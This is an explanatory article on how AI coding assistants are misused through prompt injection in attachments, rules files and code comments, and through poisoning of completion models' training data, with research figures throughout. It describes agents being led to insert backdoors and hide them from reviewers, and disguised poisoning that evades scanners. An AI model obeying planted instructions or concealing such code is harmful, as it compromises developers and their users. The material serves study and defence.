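# Misuse of AI coding assistants to insert backdoors, leak data and produce harmful content

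## How coding assistants work and how they can be steered

An AI coding assistant is a tool, built on a language model, that helps people write, explain, test or change software, usually from inside a code editor. Examples include GitHub Copilot, Amazon Q, Cursor and Claude Code. The early products only proposed the next piece of code at the cursor. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates that generation to 2020–2022, places chat-based assistants in 2022–2024, and describes the period since 2024 as dominated by agents, which open files, run commands and browse the web with little supervision. These changes have given attackers more openings. They were mostly limited to a completion tool's training data and output, but a paragraph on a public web page may be enough to steer an agent.

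Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in 2025 that both users and outside attackers could misuse coding assistants. An assistant can insert a backdoor, which is hidden code in a program that gives an outsider access or control. It can leak private data, including secrets (the passwords, access keys and tokens that open an account or system). It can also produce harmful content that its vendor meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon.

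### Four features and one small task

Suppose a developer needs a function that accepts usernames made of 3 to 20 unaccented letters, digits or underscores, and rejects all others. This task comes from *Test existing code with AI*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, and is simple enough to illustrate all four features that matter here.

With autocomplete, the developer types the function's name, perhaps under a comment stating the rule, and pauses. According to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow*, Copilot gathers the code before and after the cursor, the file's name and type, and material from adjacent open tabs. It then proposes the rest of the function in the editor, styled differently from the existing code. It can also propose changes or deletions elsewhere in the file. GitHub states in its *Application card* for inline suggestions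 that nothing enters the file until the developer accepts it. A person therefore always checks the proposal, though they may only glance at it before pressing Tab.

In chat, the developer asks for the function in ordinary language. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat lists what is sent with the question: the name of the repository (the project's store of code), open files, earlier messages and, where an administrator allows it, web search results. Some assistants also let the developer attach a file, folder, whole repository or web address. All of this material is the context. The assistant replies with code and an explanation, and the project doesn't change until the developer copies the code over or clicks a button to apply it. Unit 42 expects many people to add the code and run it before checking whether the output looks right.

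Coding assistants can generate unit tests from existing code. A unit test is a short program that checks whether part of a larger program gives the expected result. For the username function, the useful tests try names of 2, 3, 20 and 21 characters, because mistakes are common at the limits. The assistant reads the function and proposes inputs, expected results and the statements that compare them with the actual results. If it infers the expected results from the function itself, it can preserve a bug. For example, if the function wrongly accepts 21 characters, the assistant writes a test that treats 21 characters as valid, and the test passes. The developer can read the test before running it, but most people afterwards look at whether it passed or failed. Because a test is itself a program, running it executes whatever code it contains.

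In agent mode, the developer gives the assistant a goal instead of a question. Asked to add a username check to a sign-up form, the agent finds the form, reads the related code, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Visual Studio Code's *Understand AI agents* describes this loop using a similar form as its example. The language model itself can only produce text, as Kasper (2026) explains in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*. The surrounding software, which developers call the harness, finds any tool requests in that text, checks them, carries them out and adds the results to the next prompt. One message from the developer can set off many such rounds.

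How much a developer sees before an agent's work takes effect varies. Some actions wait for approval, while others, such as reading project files, run at once. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a less obvious gap. The editor let the developer keep or undo each edit, but the agent had already written the change to disk, where other programs could pick it up. In spring 2026, GitHub introduced a setting, in public preview, that lets agents approve their own actions until the task is complete (GitHub, 2026). A developer who chooses it may see little before the finished result.

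### From the editor to the model and back

All four features process requests in a similar way. The editor collects context and combines it with the request. The software then adds the system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions on the assistant's role and limits. In agent mode, it also adds descriptions of the available tools. Kasper reports that the VS Code team writes different system prompts for different models, because some work best with a few lines and others need detailed rules. For inline suggestions, the system prompt requires the assistant to refuse requests that may breach GitHub's content policies.

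The assembled prompt then goes to a proxy, a server between the editor and the model. In *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, Salva, GitHub's vice president of product, describes the proxy's checks. It tests the prompt for hate speech, sexual content, violence and signs of self-harm, for relevance to programming, and for attempts to extract information about how the system works. If the prompt passes, the model generates a response, which returns through the same proxy. The proxy repeats the tests for toxic language and relevance, and looks for obvious bugs and common security flaws. It also cuts responses short where they contain identifiers such as email addresses or passwords written into code. An optional filter blocks suggestions longer than about 150 characters that match public code. The editor then displays what remains of the response.

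GitHub's current documentation for chat is more guarded than that general account. The company writes that Copilot Chat "may include" content filtering, and that filters run on prompts and responses "when enabled", so some filters may be off in some products.

In addition to placing filters outside the model, vendors train the model itself to decline harmful requests, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. An assistant trained this way refuses when asked in chat for bomb-making instructions. But this learned refusal is strongest on inputs that resemble the training examples. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *While GitHub Copilot Excels at Coding, Does It Ensure Responsible Output?*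 that most safety training concerns natural language, while a completion tool mostly receives code.

Autocomplete also has less time to respond than chat does. According to Cheney's *How GitHub Copilot Serves 400 Million Completion Requests a Day*, Copilot's completion service answered in under 200 milliseconds on average in late 2024. Chat users will wait several seconds for a reply, but an autocomplete suggestion is useless if it arrives after the developer has typed the line. Cheng and colleagues argue that this deadline limits, and so weakens, the security checks a vendor can run on the output.

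The deadline is probably not the whole explanation, because completion often runs on a different model from chat. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that general chat models are poor at filling gaps in existing code because they repeat what comes before the cursor or overwrite what comes after it. GitHub therefore trained a specialised model and rewarded it for writing valid code in the project's style, staying relevant to the surrounding file, and saving the developer work. None of these rewards is for declining a request. GitHub does test its completion models with hostile inputs when it changes the base model, and the refusal rule in the system prompt still applies. Even so, the completion model was trained to continue code rather than to answer a person, so its default behaviour differs from a chat model's.

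### Why data can pass for instructions

The editor sends the server a request made up of separate messages, each labeled with a role: system for the vendor's instructions, user for what the developer typed, assistant for earlier replies, and tool for results such as the contents of a web page. GitHub's researcher explains that software on the server then combines these messages into a single text for the model. In that text, only markers separate the messages, and the model has to have learned in training what they imply.

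Suppose the developer asks for a summary of a bug report about the username function, and the report contains an instruction addressed to the assistant. The developer regards the whole report as data, but the model receives one stream of text in which that instruction looks much like the others. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this with an old weakness of databases, in which a website passes on something typed into a form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can fix that weakness by sending commands and values to the database separately, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. The NCSC concludes that prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix.

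Sometimes the role labels do not distinguish a developer's text from a stranger's. Unit 42 found that when a user attaches a file or web page in a typical chat session, the assistant places it in a message before the typed question and gives both the same human role.

Research on models' internal activity suggests that correct labels would not be enough either. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes probes that detect from this activity which role marker surrounds a passage. The researchers built the probes using identical passages of ordinary web text wrapped in each of five markers, so the probes could pick up only the effect of the marker. They then tested text whose style contradicted its marker, and found that the style had the stronger effect. Injected text that sounded like a given role took on that role inside the model, along with its privileges. Other cues had a similar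 effect, including the text's position and a plain statement of who was supposedly speaking. This partly explains why such attacks work, since an attacker cannot forge the marker but can write in any style.

Prompt injection is input that makes a model depart from the instructions it should follow. In direct prompt injection, the assistant's user enters this input, while in the indirect form an attacker places it in material that the assistant later reads for someone else. Unit 42 demonstrated the indirect form with a file of scraped social-media posts, one of which led an assistant to add a backdoor to the data-analysis code its user had requested.

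Vendors counter this partly by training models to give the system prompt the highest priority, followed by the user, then tool results and other outside content. Maloyan and Namiot judge that this training reduces attacks but doesn't eliminate them. GitHub's researcher came to a similar view in 2025, after misleading GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 through tool results. Newer models have since replaced all three, and new tests are needed to show how well they resist such attacks. They still receive all their input as a single stream of text.

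### Users who misuse an assistant, and outsiders who steer one

A user who misuses a coding assistant knows what the output is and wants it. That user controls nearly everything the model receives, including the typed request, the open files and even the file names. Some assistants call the model directly from the user's machine, which gives the user even more control. Unit 42, for example, wrote a small program that posed as the editor and supplied its own system prompt. The harm from this misuse falls mostly on third parties. Telling users to review the output offers no protection when they asked for it, so the vendor has to provide the defences, which are refusal training, filters and limits on access.

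The weakest outside attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's threat model can post bug reports, write comments in public code, or publish documentation and web pages. A stronger one can publish a tool or extension that developers install. Maloyan and Namiot assume that neither can alter the system prompt or the developer's own messages. The victim of these attacks is the developer, who asked for something harmless.

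Refusal training is less useful in this case because the actions involved are often ordinary. Agents routinely read configuration files and open web pages, and whether this is harmful depends on who asked for it and where the contents go. Vendors therefore try to filter the agent's input and limit what it can send out. GitHub, for instance, strips hidden characters and invisible comments from bug reports before its cloud agent receives them, and restricts that agent's internet access. Approval prompts and isolated environments serve the same purpose.

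An outsider can also poison the training data, which means planting examples in it so that the model later produces what the attacker wants. Researchers often call a poisoned model "backdoored", but this is different from a backdoor in a program. A program's backdoor consists of lines of code in one project, where a careful reviewer can find and delete them. Poisoning changes the model's numerical weights, which nobody can read line by line, and it may affect every developer who uses that model. An attacker may poison a model so that it suggests backdoors or other weak code. An indirect prompt injection can lead to the same backdoor without changing the model, and the injection's influence normally ends when the contaminated text leaves the context.

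### Insecure code without an attacker

Assistants also write insecure code when nobody is attacking them. In 2024 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave five models the same prompts, chosen because they were likely to produce insecure code. Almost half of the snippets contained bugs, many of them potentially exploitable.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but security still trails function. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) calls this shortfall the *functionality-security gap*, the difference between how often a model's code appears to work and how often that code also passes a set of security tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports the gap for the strongest models of October 2026. On SusVibes, a benchmark that applies both kinds of test, every frontier model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security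 tests. But in the same evaluation, models that solved more programming problems also wrote safer code by default. Across thirteen models, the correlation between the programming score and one of the security scores was 0.97.

Accidental flaws are a different problem from misuse. Nobody chose them, there may be no one waiting to exploit them, and the remedies are the familiar ones of better training, testing and review. But they complicate the study of attacks. A vulnerable suggestion from a poisoned model may look exactly like one that a clean model produces by accident, so researchers studying poisoning need to count how often the clean model makes the same mistake.

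### Reading an attack success rate

Most experiments on misuse report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model or assistant did what the attacker wanted. The rate depends heavily on what each experiment counts as an attempt and as a success.

One test may count a success when the model starts to answer a forbidden question, while another may require an expert to find the answer usable. Tests may also differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If each try works 5% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a study allowing one try could accurately report 5% for the same assistant that scores 64% in a study allowing twenty.

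Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on faulty comparisons. Either the two rates being compared measure different things, or one of them doesn't measure what it is meant to very well.

The attacker's effort affects the results as much as the scoring does. Maloyan and Namiot collected results for six products and methods meant to detect prompt injection. One of them, from the company Protect AI, had a reported bypass rate below 5%, but when researchers adapted their attacks to that defence, 93% got through. These figures can both be correct, because the first covers attacks prepared without the detector in mind and the second covers attacks adjusted repeatedly until they work. An attack success rate of 40% for one assistant in one study and 80%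 for another assistant in a different study therefore does not show that the first is safer. To compare them, someone has to run both through the same test, with the same goals, number of tries and standard of success.

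## Backdoors written because of contaminated files

For its 2025 demonstration, Unit 42 imagined a developer who wanted to analyse a collection of posts from the social network X. The researchers attached a small sample of posts to a chat and asked the assistant for code that would work out the data's format and draw insights from it. The assistant returned a plausible Python program that loaded the posts, counted them and plotted the results. When run, the program would also have contacted an attacker's server and carried out whatever command came back, through a function that appeared to fetch extra data for the analysis.

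One of the attached posts caused this. Unit 42 had put a fake error message in it, followed by instructions that gave the assistant a second, secret task. Unit 42 had adapted this text from a published attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

Attachments came before the typed question and in the user's role, which helped the attack. Unit 42's diagram of a typical session shows the assistant replying with a short "Ok" after the attachment. By the time the model reached the real question, the conversation already contained what looked like consent to the planted instruction.

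The attack relied on the model's programming skill to find an excuse for the extra code and a natural place to put it. Since the user wanted data analysis in Python, the model wrote the backdoor as a Python function for getting more data. Unit 42 points out that it could just as well have used JavaScript, C++ or Java. So an attacker who contaminates a public source doesn't need to know who will read it or what they are building.

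Unit 42 advises users to read suggested code before running it, to look closely at what they attach, and to approve commands manually where the tool allows it. Reading the code could have worked here if the user had wondered why analyzing a saved file required an outside server. The advice to check attachments is harder to follow, because people give large files to an assistant to avoid reading them.

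Unit 42 does not report how often such an attack works. It simulated one scenario with one contaminated file. It does not name the assistant it used, so there is no vendor response to consider.

### Rules files

A contaminated attachment affects the chat where it is attached, but a contaminated rules file can do damage for much longer because the assistant consults it whenever it works on the project. A rules file is a text file, kept with the project, that tells the assistant which coding standards and structure to follow and which libraries to use. Many developers copy theirs from public collections.

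Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, described an attack that the company Pillar Security named the Rules File Backdoor. The company's researchers wrote a rules file that looked like harmless advice about web pages. They hid further instructions in it using invisible Unicode characters. (Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, and some of its characters only control how neighbouring text behaves.) A person looking at the file saw nothing unusual, but the model received the hidden instructions too.

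The researchers then asked Cursor's agent mode for a simple web page. The page it wrote included a line that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled, and the assistant's reply didn't mention the line. The attacker can change the script later and so keep influencing the page. Pillar showed the same attack in GitHub Copilot. The hidden text presented the addition as a security requirement and told the assistant not to mention it.

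Once a team accepts a contaminated rules file, the file can affect all of its members' later sessions, and copies of the project often include it. An attacker might post the file in a forum, put it in a starter template or propose it as a contribution to a public project. A person normally reviews such contributions, but GitHub's review page did not show the hidden characters either.

Pillar told Cursor about the problem on 26 February 2025. Cursor answered on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to that position after Pillar sent more details. Pillar told GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, GitHub added a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text.

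The vendors' answer is reasonable for the page in the demonstration, which was short and showed the added line in plain view. It is weaker when an agent changes twenty files at once, and it doesn't help the person who approves the rules file, where the dangerous part was invisible. GitHub's warning does help that person, but only against one way of hiding text. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched the README files, or introductory pages, of two million popular projects on GitHub. They found text hidden from people and addressed to AI in 107 of them, most of it harmless. In 105 cases the text was hidden in HTML comments, which web pages don't display. Only one case used invisible Unicode.

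### AIShellJack

Like Unit 42, Karliner gives no success rate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured one for attacks through rules files, using a testing framework called AIShellJack. They prepared 314 instructions from a public library of small tests that security teams run to check whether their defences notice an intruder. The instructions cover 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of what real attackers do. They removed openly hostile words such as "steal" and inserted the instructions, one at a time, into five rules files from a popular public collection.

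The researchers paired each rules file with a real open-source project of between 1,400 and 10,000 lines. A script opened the project in the editor, asked the assistant to refactor it (tidy the code without changing what it does) according to the rules, and recorded every command the assistant ran in the next three minutes. The assistants could run commands without asking for approval. The researchers tested Cursor 1.2.2 on all five projects, with Cursor set to choose the model automatically. On the TypeScript project, they also tested Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They ran each test once, for a total of 2,826 runs across the nine combinations.

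When Cursor chose the model, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On the TypeScript project the rate was 83.4%, and it fell to 69.1% with Claude 4 Sonnet and to 73.9% or 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro (the paper gives both figures). Attacks on Copilot succeeded less often with the same two models, at 52.2% for Claude and 41.1% for Gemini. The software around the model therefore made a large difference, but nobody has shown which part of it was responsible.

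An attack counted as a success if the assistant ran a command that at least partly matched the planted instruction. Liu and colleagues checked 339 runs by hand and found that their automatic scoring identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy. In 89.6% of the successes, the assistant carried out the whole action. Rates for completed attacks would therefore be about a tenth lower than the published ones.

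The attacks succeeded least often against Copilot with Gemini, which ran only ordinary development commands in 44.9% of its runs. It seems to have ignored the planted instruction more often than it objected to it. Cursor with Gemini occasionally flagged a command as sensitive and asked for a review, but no one was there to respond in these tests.

Liu and colleagues also tested 20 of the attacks in Cursor with different wordings. Between 15 and 19 succeeded each time they changed the developer's request, but the number ranged from 0 to 19 when they changed the introduction to the planted instruction. A tester who chose an ineffective wording could have concluded that Cursor was safe.

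Later work casts doubt on the first of these results. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) covers newer combinations, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user's task affected the outcome in all of them. Attacks succeeded most often, and the agent gave a warning least often, when the user asked it to run the project's tests. The variations in AIShellJack may have been too few to show this, as they covered only five requests and one category of attack.

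AIShellJack mostly tests attacks that run commands on the developer's machine. Attacks that would give an intruder lasting access succeeded 62.7% of the time in Cursor. The result closest to a backdoor in the code came from testing a defence that restricts which commands an assistant may run. To get around it, Liu and colleagues rewrote the planted instruction so that the assistant would put the harmful command in a program file instead. They tried all 314 attacks this way on a Python project, and in 277 of them (88.2%) the resulting code contained the harmful pattern. The command would then run when the developer next started the program, without any request for approval. If vendors restrict only the terminal, an attacker can therefore put a backdoor in the project instead.

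Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors and contributed a fix for a related flaw in an open-source coding agent. A follow-up, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lists other carriers of hidden instructions, including source files, web pages, connected services and skills, which are packaged instructions that developers share much as they share rules files. In the editor Windsurf, even a file's name could carry an attack. Several of the flaws described in the follow-up affected only older versions of Cursor, so vendors can block particular routes of attack. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that new routes will keep appearing as long as assistants cannot separate a developer's instructions from outside text.

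### Newer agents

The editors and models in AIShellJack date from 2025, but rules files were still a weak point in October 2026. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes an attack in which text planted in a rules file leads an agent to use a package the attacker controls instead of a familiar one. The package can contain the backdoor, while the developer's own code shows little more than an unfamiliar name. The researchers refined the planted text on OpenHands, an open-source agent, and then used it unchanged on other products. It worked on up to 98% of tasks in Cursor. The most resistant product was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it worked on 31% to 59% of tasks.

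More ordinary injections succeed less often. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), they succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and in 16.7% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under attack, Claude Code also completed fewer of the users' legitimate tasks (36.7%, compared with 70% for Codex), and an agent that gets less done has fewer chances to do harm.

The attacks in these two papers differ too much to compare directly, but rules files are probably the easier route for an attacker. Vendors can train a model to distrust instructions in a web page or a bug report, because those are rarely supposed to contain any. But developers want the assistant to obey the instructions in a rules file, so it has to judge whether the developer would have wanted each rule, which is much harder than ignoring the file.

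### Instructions in code comments

Comments are notes that programmers write for one another in code. The computer skips them when it runs the program, but a language model reads them along with the rest of the code. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested what happens when a comment contains a request for insecure code.

The researchers prepared 700 unfinished pieces of a Python web application. A comment in each one described what the missing code should do in a way that called for one of ten common weaknesses, such as letting a visitor's input run as a database command. For comparison, they used 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments. They gave all 1,400 tasks to ten models, including versions of StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5, Granite and CodeLlama, and took one answer per task from each, or 14,000 in total. Five automatic detectors then examined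 each answer, which counted as vulnerable if any of them reported a weakness of at least medium severity.

With the insecure comments, between 77.4% and 92.3% of each model's answers were vulnerable, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on the ordinary tasks. Training a model to follow instructions made little difference, since models with that training averaged 84.5% and those without it 86.5%. Larger models weren't safer either, at least within the narrow range tested, from 3 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

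One of the detectors looked for patterns that might overlap with the weaknesses the comments requested, so the researchers repeated the scoring without it. The rates fell to between about 62% and 79% for eight of the models, and to between 46% and 54% for the other two. The effect remained, but its measured size depends noticeably on that detector.

A bigger reservation is that every prompt told the model to complete the parts of the code marked by the comment, and nothing in the prompt suggested that a stranger had written that comment. A model that followed it was therefore doing what the user asked. In Unit 42's case, by contrast, the planted text gave instructions that differed from the user's request. The ordinary tasks are also an imperfect baseline. Every attack task involved a visitor's input reaching a sensitive operation, but most ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for such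 a mistake. Munir and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say their results measure the models' compliance, not complete attacks on a product.

The experiment shows that these small, openly available models barely resist an insecure instruction once it has become part of the job. Commercial assistants mostly run on far larger models with more safety training. Munir and colleagues report that in July 2026 DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of these larger models, refused a direct request to write code with a certain weakness, but wrote it when the same aim appeared as a comment in unfinished code. They present this single example as an illustration and do not count it toward their results.

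A weakness of this kind is almost as useful as a backdoor to an attacker who asked for it and knows where it is, though it isn't quite a backdoor because it gives no one in particular access. It also looks like an honest mistake, which helps the attacker.

Munir and colleagues tested whether automatic screening would catch the vulnerable answers before a developer received them:

| Screen | Share of vulnerable answers caught |
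|---|---|
| Bandit, a standard security checker for Python | 21.4% |
| Taint analysis, which follows outside input to risky operations | 32.1% |
| A small language model, Phi-3, acting as judge | 71.0% |
| All three together | 78.4% |

These figures slightly overstate how well the screens work, because each screen was also one of the detectors that decided which answers were vulnerable. When the researchers corrected for this, the combined figure fell to 74.5%, so the screens missed about a quarter of the vulnerable answers. The researchers recommend training models to treat instructions from outside sources as data, but they did not test that defence.

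### A public competition and the vendors' figures

In the experiments so far, a few researchers wrote the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that opened the task to the public and offered $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition, with sponsors that included AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. Participants tried to mislead 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved coding agents. In one type of coding scenario, a user asks the agent to fix a bug and the attacker tries to make it insert a backdoor.

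Altogether, 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 2.51% in the coding scenarios, compared with 4.82% for agents that used other tools and 3.13% for agents that operated a computer through its screen. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training because the organisers built these scenarios from real coding sessions.

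These rates are far below AIShellJack's, but the two tests counted different things. In most of the competition's scenarios, the agent had to perform the harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. The total number of attempts includes all of the beginners' failed experiments, and an attempt could count as a success only if the participant submitted it for judging. Most of the competition's models were also newer, though both tests included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

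Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for this kind of attack, since participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know that much. But an average over all attempts is also a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do with a good attack. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet at least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition. At least one succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The organisers later tried successful attacks on other models, and the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the rest. An attacker who defeats the strongest model can therefore reuse the attack widely.

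Anthropic has since published lower figures for newer models. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported from the company's documentation that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites the June documentation, where attackers who adapt to the model's responses had a success rate in coding of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The higher rate for Opus in June seems more likely to reflect harder attacks than a model that is easier to mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model behind both as the company's most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

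The trend is encouraging, but a developer's choice of product matters as much as the date. Users of another assistant can infer very little from a rate for the newest Claude model. The vendor's tests also may not include a contaminated rules file, which caused many more problems in the independent experiments.

### Repeated attempts

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but over 100 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same calculation for other rates, reading Fable 5's 0.41% as a rate per attempt, gives:

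| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41% (Fable 5, coding) | 4% | 34% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 2.51% (competition, coding) | 22% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not fully independent. In the competition, attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again on that model at least half of the time. An average success rate of 1% could therefore come from 100 attacks of which 98 never work and two work half of the time. Repeating an attack would then succeed only if it were one of those two, usually within a few tries. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 also suggest that attempts are not fully independent. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but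 the measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

Whether outcomes are independent matters less to an attacker who contaminates something popular. If 10,000 agents read the same rules file and each has a 1% chance of following the hidden instruction, the attacker can expect an average of about 100 compromised projects, whether or not the outcomes are related.

The danger depends on how many attempts agents encounter, and on GitHub that number seems to be small so far. Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text addressed to AI in 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Many aimed at stealing credentials, and one was a real request for a backdoor. The owner of a small game let a coding agent build features that players asked for, and one player's request included a secret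 advantage for that player and an instruction to hide it from reviewers.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None of the attacks worked on any of the five after the researchers removed HTML comments from the text. This defence is easy to apply, but it also removes comments that serve a legitimate purpose. Two-thirds of the hidden messages they found came from projects that use such comments to coordinate their own agents. The defence also doesn't cover visible text, so it would have missed the contaminated post in Unit 42's demonstration, which was an ordinary entry in a data file.

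## Autocomplete trained on poisoned code

Cleaning the text that an assistant reads doesn't protect against an attack made earlier, during the model's training. A completion model is trained on a large collection of public code to predict what comes next in a program. If an attacker adds files to that collection in which an unsafe line follows a certain kind of code, called the *trigger*, the model learns that pattern too. It then suggests the unsafe line when a developer's file contains the trigger and behaves normally elsewhere, so tests of its general quality show nothing wrong.

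For example, a program that turns a password into an encryption key repeats a calculation many times, because each repetition slows down anyone who is guessing passwords. The programmer has to choose the number of repetitions, and a poisoned model can suggest one that is far too low. The program will still run and accept the right password, so a programmer who doesn't know the recommended minimum has no reason to be suspicious.

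Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, were the first to show that poisoning works on code completion. The weaknesses they planted were low repetition counts, a weak encryption setting and an obsolete version of the protocol that secures web connections. They trained two kinds of model on 2,800 popular GitHub projects, one based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other built like Pythia, a Microsoft extension to Visual Studio. They planted at least 800 files for each weakness but do not say what share of the training code this was.

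Before the attack, the GPT-2 model put the unsafe option first in 0% to 2% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 77%, 91% or 100%, depending on the weakness. The attack worked less well on Pythia, which put the obsolete protocol first in 40% of cases and never put the weak encryption setting first. Both models remained as accurate as before on ordinary code. The attacker never touches the developer's files or prompts, because the developer's own code contains the trigger.

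Schuster and colleagues also tried to target a single project by linking the unsafe line to text that appears in most of that project's files. When they contaminated the training data, the GPT-2 model put the unsafe option first in 38% to 50% of the target's files, but also in 22% to 25% of other projects' files. When they instead trained the finished model further on the planted files, it did so in 70% to 74% of the target's files and below 1% of the others. An attacker who controls the training can therefore target a project much more precisely than one who can only post code in public.

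The researchers tested two defences that look for planted files by the unusual activity they cause inside the model. Even when given some of the attacker's files, these methods wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of the clean files. Another defence, called fine-pruning, removes the least active parts of the model and then trains it further on trusted code. In GPT-2, it almost eliminated the unsafe first suggestions but lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points. In Pythia, accuracy fell by up to 6.9 points. Vendors are unlikely to accept that loss to guard against an attack they have no sign of.

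### Planted examples that filters miss

The 2020 attack did not hide its unsafe lines. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, reproduced it with a different weakness and found that a single existing rule in Semgrep, a security scanner, caught every planted file. A vendor could run such a scanner over its training data and discard whatever it flagged. *TrojanPuzzle* introduced two new attacks designed to evade this defence.

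The simpler attack, Covert, hides the bad examples in the documentation text inside code files. Scanners usually skip this text, as they skip comments, but the model learns from it. A defender could still search the whole file for the unsafe phrase. TrojanPuzzle is meant to defeat that search too by never including the complete phrase in the training examples. The model learns to fill a gap in the phrase with a word from elsewhere in the file. If a developer's file contains the missing word, the model assembles the unsafe line.

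The researchers tested the attacks on a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller collection of 80,000 Python files, 160 (0.2%) of which they had planted. For each of four common weaknesses, they cut off 40 real files just before the safe line and checked whether any of the model's first ten suggestions contained the unsafe line.

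Covert succeeded on 41.3% of the files, almost as often as the undisguised attack (41.9%). TrojanPuzzle succeeded on 20.4%. Before the poisoning, the same model produced the unsafe lines for about 4% of the files on average, so the planted examples account for most of these successes. With fifty suggestions per file, TrojanPuzzle's rate rose to 38.5%, but hardly any developers look through that many.

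TrojanPuzzle works only if the missing word appears in the developer's file, which was true of 98% of the relevant files for one security weakness but only 37% for another. All the attacks were least successful with an unsafe line that was very rare in public code, so poisoning seems to work best for mistakes that programmers already make. More training didn't help the attacker. For one weakness, TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell from 52.5% after two passes through the training files to 17.5% after ten. Aghakhani and colleagues had expected the opposite, because image classifiers tend to learn planted examples more fully as training continues.

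A developer who accepts a suggestion from a model poisoned by Covert or TrojanPuzzle gets an ordinary unsafe line, which a scanner can still find in the finished project. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeBreaker, an attack designed to avoid this detection. It uses GPT-4 to rewrite the unsafe code so that it stays vulnerable but neither scanners nor language models recognise it as dangerous. The poisoned model then learns to suggest the disguised version. The disguise can therefore get the planted file past the vendor's filter and the suggestion past the developer's scanner.

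Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, re-ran all of these attacks on CodeGen, using three weaknesses and 80,000 clean files. For most attacks they planted 20 files, or 0.025% of the total. TrojanPuzzle needed 140 because it uses several variants of each example. For one of the weaknesses, they also measured how many planted files evaded CodeQL, a widely used security scanner, and a language model used as a detector.

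| Attack | Planted files | Attack success, by weakness | Planted files CodeQL missed | Planted files the language model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 20 | 52–89% | 53% | 77% |
| Covert | 20 | 35–76% | 100% | 83% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 140 | 17–23% | 100% | 89% |
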